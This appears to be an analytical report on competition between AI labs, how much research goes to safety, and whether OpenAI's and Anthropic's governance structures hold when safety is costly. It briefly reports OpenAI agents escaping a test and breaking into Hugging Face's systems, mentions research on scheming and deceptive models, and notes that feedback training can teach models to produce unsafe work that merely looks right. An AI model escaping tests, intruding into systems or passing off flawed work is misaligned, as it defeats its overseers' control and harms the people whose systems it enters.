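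The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a lab can respond to what it learns about its rival after the race has begun. Shared danger doesn't explain the disagreement, since a disaster hurts everyone in both models. In *Racing to the Precipice* each lab chooses its safety level once, so a lab that knows its rival's capability can work out how much safety it must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any time, so they can use the same knowledge to punish a rival that breaks an understanding. If the delay before discovery is very long, punishment comes too late to matter, and at intermediate levels of danger the restraint collapses.

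AI labs release new systems every few months and can react to one another, which supports Fudenberg and Koh's assumption. The older model may be more accurate in the last months before some decisive advance, when a lab that reacts has no time to catch up. Openness about progress could then be useful for years but become dangerous in those last months.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator such as METR inside each company to follow its unreleased models. The evaluator could report how far a lab had advanced, or that it had sped up, without revealing its methods. This would suit someone who wants to withhold capability research, though learning that something is possible can help a rival decide what to try.

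### Training from human feedback

Sharing safety work and withholding capability work requires telling the two apart. Dung uses a distinction by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that seems to help. A developer's safety range is the most capable AI it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable AI it has developed or deployed. The developer is safe as long as the range stays above the frontier. A safety finding would then be one that raises the range, and a capability finding one that raises the frontier.

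Training from human feedback does both. In its usual form it has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one.
2. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. The developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

If the people in the first step prefer a refusal over instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse. If they prefer working code over broken code, it gets better at programming, and the same software is used for both. The training also turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions, which makes it much easier to sell. OpenAI's six months of work on GPT-4 served both safety and capabilities.

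As models take on tasks that people struggle to check, training them on human feedback may keep making them more useful while doing less to make them safe. People can judge whether a short answer is polite, but they may approve a long piece of code that contains a dangerous flaw they can't see. The model then learns to produce work that looks right, even if it is unsafe.

The example of the two labs shows how much this overlap could matter. Suppose outside researchers publish a version of the method that halves the cost of safety for both labs. If the gap between the labs stays at 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50%. If the method also lets the rival close half the gap, the chance returns to 75%, and if the rival closes more than half, publication makes the race more dangerous. Bostrom's condition about spilling over therefore means, in this example, that the method must close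 less than half the gap. Before publishing, the researchers would have to guess how much the method would change both the cost of safety and the gap.

A lab could try to divide a training method, publishing the parts that help with safety and withholding the rest. The instructions for the people who compare answers, the list of dangerous requests and the record of failures would help other labs make their models safer. The training code, and the settings that make it run efficiently, would help them more with capability. But outsiders who saw only the safety material couldn't repeat the training or find out why it failed. Someone could also misuse that material by reversing the preferences in a published set of comparisons and training a model to help with the dangerous requests.

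A company also has an interest in whether its research is classed as safety or capabilities. It can label a valuable technique a capability and keep it, or label a product improvement as safety research and take credit for publishing it. An outside reviewer would have less reason to do either, but would still be uncertain about the research's effects.

The problem is smaller for old methods, given Bostrom's point about timing. The basic method of training from human feedback is public and developers use it widely, so a lab that explained it again would reveal almost nothing. The choice is hardest when only one lab has a new method and nobody yet knows whether it will do more for safety or for capability.

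## How much research companies devote to safety

If competition crowds out safety, companies are likely to do little safety research, or at least little that doesn't help them sell products. Frontier labs publish few figures on how they divide their money, staff and computing power, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders who have counted papers, blog posts and job titles.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

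The largest count, from 2026, covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
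|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Most of the growth in safety research across the field came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off the commercial boom, so the boom did not stop that growth.

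Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by training models to behave as intended (457), defending them against inputs designed to fool them (298) and attacking them to find their faults (286). Another 55 papers test for dangerous capabilities, and 34 deal with models that scheme or deceive. Nine are about control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Each paper is counted under only one subject, so some work on control may be listed under monitoring (53) or safeguards (199).

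Few of the safety papers were linked to the companies. A search of the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for the names of safety organisations and funders found Google DeepMind on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, together at most about a tenth of the roughly 2,300 papers searched. In 2026, only 150 of 954 papers had a link to any organisation or funder on the list. The search probably missed about 10% of affiliations, which would not change these results much. The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% mostly reflects what researchers elsewhere chose to study, so it is weak evidence about how the frontier labs divide their own work.

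### Companies compared with universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups directly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify the papers on safety and reliability, and found 1,178. Their category is broader than the one in the conference count because it includes topics such as bias.

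Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', after adjusting for papers with authors from several institutions. We would expect the universities to have the larger share if profit simply drove researchers away from safety.

Strauss and colleagues criticize the companies' choice of safety problems, saying that corporate research increasingly concentrates on training and testing models before release. To find work on the risks of products in use, they searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and similar subjects. Papers containing these words made up 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'.

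The table shows some of their counts, with the number per 1,000 papers in brackets.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 24 (16) | 28 (8) |
| Finance | 9 (6) | 36 (10) |
| Medicine | 9 (6) | 53 (15) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (5) | 53 (15) |
| Flattery, persuasion and addictive features | 6 (4) | 16 (4) |

Relative to their total output, companies published twice as much as universities on errors and about a third as much on misinformation. This fits the commercial explanation, since errors annoy paying customers, while misinformation often harms other people. The results for medicine fit less well, because hospitals are customers too. The counts are also small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other terms.

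The universities' 6% suggests that freedom from the profit motive is not enough to produce this research. Academics rarely see records of how people use AI products because companies keep them private, partly out of concern that they could help someone sue. Strauss and colleagues also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, a concern with human extinction that leads researchers to study the model itself rather than its everyday uses. Someone who shares that concern would call this a sensible priority, since testing a model before release may be the only chance to prevent a catastrophe.

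### Why publications cannot reveal budgets

A company chooses what to publish, and it has more reason to publish a safety method than a discovery that would help a rival build a better model. Let *s* be the true share of a company's projects that are about safety, *p* the fraction of safety projects it publishes, and *q* the fraction of capability projects it publishes. Safety's share of its publications is then

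sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

Suppose 10% of a company's projects are about safety and the rest are about capabilities. If it publishes 80% of its safety projects and 30% of its capability projects, safety makes up 23% of its publications. If competition then leads it to publish only 10% of its capability projects, that share rises to 47%, even though its research has not changed.

A modest bias in what companies publish would reverse the comparison with universities. If companies were twice as likely to publish a safety project as a capability project, then by the same formula, a 16% safety share of their papers would correspond to about 9% of their projects. That is below the universities' 12%, assuming that universities publish both kinds at the same rate.

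Strauss and colleagues found signs of growing secrecy. Public research on generative AI seems to have declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. Labs also keep some safety work private, for example because publishing it would show attackers how to get round a defence. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderating and filtering model outputs, though companies use such filters widely, so a count of papers can miss real safety work.

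A smaller count of the labs' own publications had all these problems. It covered 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A language model classified each one as safety work or not based on its title. By this count, the share of safety work fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

Readers soon found problems with the count, and it can't support a ranking of the three companies. It missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company puts much of its safety work. One reader listed more than a dozen posts that appeared only there, enough to matter in a sample of 86. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has nothing to do with chatbots, which makes its safety share look smaller. Another reader objected that what matters is the fraction of work on frontier language models that is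 about safety, and that labs publish little of their frontier work. The person who made the count agreed that it needed a new version, and had warned from the start that the measure might have little to do with what he wanted to know.

### Staff and computing power

Inputs such as staff and spending would be better evidence than publications. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles in early 2026 for people who work full time on safety. It found 373 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

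The firm counted broadly, including people with vague job titles and fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimate too low, but none of them offered another figure. Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373 people counted, said that all its key teams worked on safety. Such a count also leaves out an engineer who spends half the week on safety tests, and it compares safety staff with a total that includes people who do no research.

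In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which was supposed to prevent AI from disempowering or wiping out humanity. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and that its computing budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it, following the resignations of both leaders.

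The promise was also vague. Quartz reported that, according to one person, OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. The team seems to have received less than either. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that it got only 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. These accounts show that a public promise of a percentage means little if nobody outside the company can check it. However, they depend heavily on unnamed sources and concern one team, so they don't establish how much computing power OpenAI gave to safety altogether.

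In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the figure was 12%. Both figures are on the low side because Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. But they cover only one week and only research computing. Safety's share of all the company's computing was smaller, because Anthropic also uses computing power to serve customers.

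Even a small share of a company's research spending can be a large sum. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. If we assume that half of that paid for research, 6% of the research spending would be nearly $270 million in six months. That gives some support to the argument that only a business can pay for safety research on this scale.

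Anthropic is the lab best known for arguing that safety pays, but the draft prospectus for its share sale gave no figure for spending on safety research. The company said that the returns on this spending were unclear, and that safety competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Companies tend to be pessimistic in the risk section of a prospectus. Anthropic also told investors it believed that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI, in a passage quoted by Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*.

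### Which safety work pays

Companies need little outside encouragement to work on faults that soon cost them customers, such as invented facts and leaked data.

A review of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 looked for the opposite cases. Because labs keep some research private, it also asked whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. It found three areas with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

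- Model organisms of misalignment: models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a habit of deceiving people, in order to study it.
- Multi-agent safety: the dangers that arise when many AI systems deal with one another.
- Safety by design: ways of building AI so that its basic structure makes it safe, which would replace repairs to a model after training.

The forecast may have been too pessimistic about model organisms, since Anthropic has published work on them. Incentives can also change quickly. Controlling large numbers of agents became a much more urgent business problem in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from one of its tests.

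A company may even have a legal reason to avoid some research, because evidence that its own product harms users could help the people suing it. None of the papers in Strauss and colleagues' collection dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, although Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, already faced lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. But universities had published nothing on the subject either, so legal caution can't be the whole explanation.

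### When outside research replaces the companies' own

If companies will do the profitable safety work anyway, a charity that pays for the same work may achieve very little. Suppose a company adds to its safety budget as long as each extra million dollars saves it more than a million in lost sales and legal costs, and stops at $50 million. If a charity funds $10 million of the same work and publishes the results, the company can cut its own budget to $40 million and be as safe as it planned. Total spending on safety is still $50 million, and the company has $10 million more to spend on something else, perhaps capability research. Tsoy's travel agencies behave this way, because each tops up the provider's safety data to the same level.

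The argument fails if outside work makes the company's own research more productive. A free program that halves the cost of interpretability experiments could lead a company to run more of them. The charity may also do the work years earlier than the company would have, or publish something the company would have kept secret. Some people in the labs care about safety for its own sake, so budgets may not follow profit as closely as they do in the example.

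A more provocative version of the argument is that safety work might prevent small accidents that would have led people to take more precautions. Such accidents frighten companies and governments into being more careful, as the incidents of July 2026 did. This argument assumes that the next accident will be small enough to learn from and that people will respond to it sensibly. Even its supporters think it stops applying once AI systems could take over, because a failure might then be too large to recover from.

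Both versions come from a simplified model, without data on how much companies cut back when outsiders publish. Their supporters concede that replacement has probably done little harm so far, because until recently companies had few commercial reasons to do the research that matters most for preventing extinction. The practical advice that follows is for outside funders to favour work that a company would be unlikely to do within the next few months, such as ambitious new approaches to safety or methods for checking whether countries obey a treaty on AI.

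### What disclosure would settle

Computing power is a good place to start, because large computing jobs are hard to hide. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research in a statement quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside it, with about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would check figures like the 6%.

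Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more detailed system:

1. The company logs each computing job, with details such as the hours and type of chip, the user, the model and the data.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, since some chips are much faster than others.
3. It separates capability research from everything else.
4. It publishes the totals.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing power when there is no agreement to slow down. Under an agreement it takes 20%, while customers get 51%. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could cheat the basic system, but they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, the error is tolerable for measuring a capability share of 66% but too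 large for checking a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

Research that serves both safety and capability needs its own category. If a company reported that 6% of its research computing went to safety alone and another 25% to work that served both, readers would know that safety's share was between 6% and 31%, depending on what they counted. With only two categories, the company decides for readers how to count the work that serves both.

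The share of computing power that goes to customers also matters, because extra safety research could draw on it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers is preferable if finishing the takeoff period sooner would greatly improve the services they get later. Otherwise it is worth cutting capability research too. In his main case, a shift from customers to safety, concentrated in the early part of the period, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. The figures depend on his assumptions about how much safety researchers would learn, but they suggest that a lab could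 do far more safety research without slowing its capability work, if its customers accepted less service.

Figures on computing power leave out research that needs few chips, such as interviews with people harmed by a chatbot. Companies would therefore also have to report how their researchers divide their time, and break down both computing power and time by subject.

Outsiders would need several years of figures from several companies to judge whether competition has reduced safety research. A single year's totals would show only how much each company does. If safety's share of research fell whenever a rival released a stronger model, and fell most in subjects that no customer pays for, that would be strong evidence that competition crowds out safety research. If the share held steady through several such releases, that would be evidence against that claim.

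## Whether promises and legal structures hold when safety costs money

Only the people who run a company, or those who can replace them, can make it do more safety research, even if outsiders could see exactly how much it does. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual legal structures so that those people can put safety ahead of profit, and several frontier labs have published promises to stop if their models become too dangerous. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet faced a choice in which safety would cost it most of its value, but smaller tests have exposed some weaknesses.

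### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

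Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from a conventional one in an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News. Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than the company's advisers thought it was worth. Gadinis argued that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed that concern.

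But the duty is loose. Delaware law protects the directors' decision if they were informed, had no personal interest in it, and reached a balance that a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so about 20,600 shares would have been enough. Someone harmed by Claude could sue over the harm, but couldn't use this duty to make Anthropic more careful.

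There is little precedent. The few other public benefit corporations on the stock market include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva. All are much smaller, and none sells a product that its makers think could cause a worldwide catastrophe. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

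### OpenAI's profit cap and its 2023 board

OpenAI's original design went further than this. When the company created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could make up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits had grown to $5 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $4 billion.

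OpenAI's cap on investors' returns took effect only if the company was extremely successful. An investor whose stake had grown twentyfold still gained from every extra dollar of profit, and so had the same reason to dislike a delayed release as an investor in any other company. For everyday conflicts between profit and safety, OpenAI relied on the nonprofit's board, which controlled the subsidiary and didn't answer to its investors.

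On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote, but it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to accept. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Less than a week later, the board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

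The evidence is mixed on whether the crisis was a fight between safety and profit, as people often describe it. A law firm that the new board hired concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is better evidence that a board's legal power has practical limits. The directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make the employees stay, and a lab without its researchers is worth very little. A board that dismissed a chief executive for refusing to delay a dangerous model might also face the threat of losing its staff.

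### The foundation that now controls OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let it reorganise. Its for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which ended the profit cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. That stake was worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

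The foundation's power over the company comes not from that stake but from a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar, that the foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the directors. The special stock also gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions", though the company's articles of incorporation don't define that phrase. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition that opposed the restructuring and wants regulators to make OpenAI explain these arrangements to investors.

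On paper, OpenAI's rules on safety are stricter than Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, its directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, while Anthropic's directors may weigh safety against shareholders' returns. A committee of OpenAI's foundation can also halt a model's release.

But the two boards have mostly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, found that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, work on AI safety. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the foundation's deadline to appoint a second director with no seat on the company's board.

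Suppose OpenAI's managers want to release a model, but the safety committee thinks it needs six more months of testing. The committee can stop the release, but its members depend on the foundation's full board for their positions. If the dispute reached that board, a majority would take six votes. Even if Kolter and Christiano both favoured the delay, they would need votes from four directors who also help run the company.

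The delay would cost the foundation money too. If it still owned 26% of a company worth $1.3 trillion, its stake would be worth $338 billion. A delay that lowered the company's value by 5% would reduce that stake by about $17 billion, which the foundation could otherwise spend on its charitable work. A director could sincerely believe that a quick release and a richer foundation would serve the mission better.

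Some directors also have a personal financial interest in OpenAI's deals. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreement. Altman holds more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. This doesn't show that the directors would overrule the safety committee, but several of them would have money at stake in the decision.

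One advantage of dual membership is that the directors know what the company is doing. The 2023 board often didn't. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. An independent board would need its own staff and a right to information to use its power well. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that outsiders have questioned whether the safety committee has enough of either. It also notes that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which studied severe risks, shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

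### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk's suit could have tested whether a court would hold OpenAI to its founding promise. He argued that Altman and Brockman had unlawfully turned a charity into a business. He asked the court to remove Altman, undo the 2025 restructuring and award damages. Press reports of the amount he sought ranged from $79 billion to $150 billion.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury unanimously rejected Musk's claims after deliberating for less than two hours. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jurors found that he had waited too long. Under the verdict form, they had to stop once they reached that conclusion, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

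By October 2026 the court had not yet ruled on Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition, and it had sent all the parties to mediation, according to *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal analysis on the site Mondaq. Musk had promised to appeal against the May verdict but hadn't yet done so. He had asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ended.

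The result removed the largest legal threat to OpenAI's new structure but did not approve that structure. It leaves enforcement mainly to the attorneys general, who supervise charities on the public's behalf. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI's structure does at least give a public official some power over the company.

### Who fills Anthropic's board

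Anthropic completed its share sale on 19 November 2026, with a structure that divides power between its founders and an independent trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The five trustees have no financial interest in the company. They include the chair, Neil Shah, who works in global health, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trust uses a special share, Class T, to elect and remove most of the directors.

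The seven founders together own only about 10% of Anthropic, but they hold another special share, Class F, through their own company. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many other shares exist. Each founder has one vote on how to use them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four founders can outvote all the other shareholders.

The Associated Press set out how these powers combine on the seven-member board:

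| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must agree to the appointment and to any removal |
| Three | The shareholders, so in practice the founders |

The founders are likely to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires such a committee to be independent. But it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of directors, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters article carried by KSL.

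Suppose the trustees want to delay a model by six months and Dario Amodei wants to release it. The trustees can't order a delay or dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They can only choose directors. If they replaced all three of their own directors with people who favoured waiting, they would have three of the seven votes. The founders' three directors could oppose them, which would leave the decision to the seventh director. The trustees couldn't replace that director without the nominating committee's consent.

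If the founders want to delay and investors object, the founders are in a much stronger position. Investors have only 49.9% of the votes, so they can't remove the founders' directors. Outvoting the founders on the board would take all four of the other directors, three of whom answer to trustees with no money in the company. The structure therefore protects Anthropic's leaders if they decide to be careful, but gives nobody else a reliable way to make them careful.

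The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the full filing and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust's trustees. Employees hold a special stock, Class E, which carries votes only on certain matters and is allotted almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked more like a capable supervisor of an ordinary company than a body of AI safety experts. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* before the share sale, so outsiders can't check all the limits on the trust's power.

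| Who wants the costly delay | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | Can delay unless the board, which the foundation chooses, replaces him | Can delay unless four of seven directors replace him |
| The mission's guardians, against the chief executive | The safety committee can halt a release, and a dispute may go to a foundation board where six of 11 votes decide | The trust's three directors need the seventh to join them |
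| Outside shareholders | Can't choose the board | Can't outvote the founders |
| A public official | Two attorneys general can enforce the 2025 agreement | Has no such agreement to enforce |

The balance of power at Anthropic will shift as founders leave. A founder loses the vote by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for serious misconduct or a similar cause. The special share begins to expire when only two founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which carried an earlier Reuters report. The trust's influence will then grow, but the board will also split into three groups elected in different years, which makes it slower to replace.

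### Bills that arrive during a pause

Investors who can't vote a board out can still influence it, because they can refuse to lend or to buy more shares. Suppliers also have to be paid. In the final weeks before the sale, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

About $450 billion of this was for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, by an earlier count that Mowshowitz quotes from The Wall Street Journal, and Anthropic can't cancel most of it. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $45 billion a year, or about $5.2 billion every six weeks, whether or not the company trains anything. A pause in training wouldn't waste all of that money, since Anthropic could use the machines to serve customers or do safety research. But a long pause that also reduced sales would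 leave it with less revenue to pay these bills.

Anthropic entered these contracts because it expected to grow. The contracts may discourage a long delay more than any shareholder does, and neither the trust nor the founders' special share protects the company from them. Anthropic does have reserves to draw on. It held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sale later added about $79 billion.

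Anthropic warns investors in the filing that its mission may lead it to give up profitable opportunities. Amodei went further on the day of the sale, promising to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. He said "we will not bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

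### The pledges that four companies weakened

Several companies have made similar promises before in published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities the companies test for and what they will do if a model has them. Some frameworks included a pledge to pause development if a model came close to a danger threshold before adequate safeguards were ready.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped safety pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

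The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. For the index, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using public documents, test results and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

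| Company | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

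No graded company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing AI from escaping human control or causing a similar disaster.

The grades depend heavily on who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long demanded strong action against catastrophic risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and they can give more credit to companies that publish more. Of the bottom five companies, only Z.ai returned the survey, and the index recommended that all of them except xAI publish a full safety framework. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

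The finding about pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy. It is also the most relevant to whether voluntary promises hold. The companies weakened their pledges just as their models became powerful enough for the pledges to matter. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security holes in widely used software.

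A company can defend revising a promise to pause regardless of competitors by arguing that if a careful lab stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. In Gan's model, a single lab that slowed down achieved only 27% of what all three could achieve together. On this view, the promise was a mistake, and correcting it in public is more honest than leaving it in place and quietly breaking it later.

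If every lab promises to pause only when the others do, all of them can keep their promises without ever pausing. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for pauses that would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at once under terms that each could verify. None of the three offered to go first, and they did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. Competitors also have little reason to rely on a pledge that the lab making it can rewrite, which makes the cooperation needed for a joint pause harder to achieve.

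### Costs that Anthropic has accepted

Anthropic has still given up some business. In early 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and it lost a contract worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, which was a larger danger because it could have cost the company business with other military suppliers. A federal court ruled in August that the declaration was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

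The refusal shows that Anthropic will accept a loss, and a fight with its own government, to keep a limit it has set. But the limit was narrow. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's other military work, including a reported link to an air strike on a school. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that the use was within Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

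In its filing, Anthropic gives other examples of restraint. It offered an early version of Mythos to only a limited group of users because of the model's hacking skills. It has also chosen not to build image and video generators, although they would be commercially attractive. The second example is weak evidence of restraint, because the company says it wanted to save computing power for its research and safety priorities, and a company that cared only about profit might also focus on programming tools.

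Anthropic's most direct test so far came on 30 November 2026, 11 days after the share sale. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

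This was more than some readers of the filing had expected. Mowshowitz had concluded from it that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. He had also noticed that the company expected to lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to speed up its own AI research. The 14-day wait directly interferes with that plan, though only briefly.

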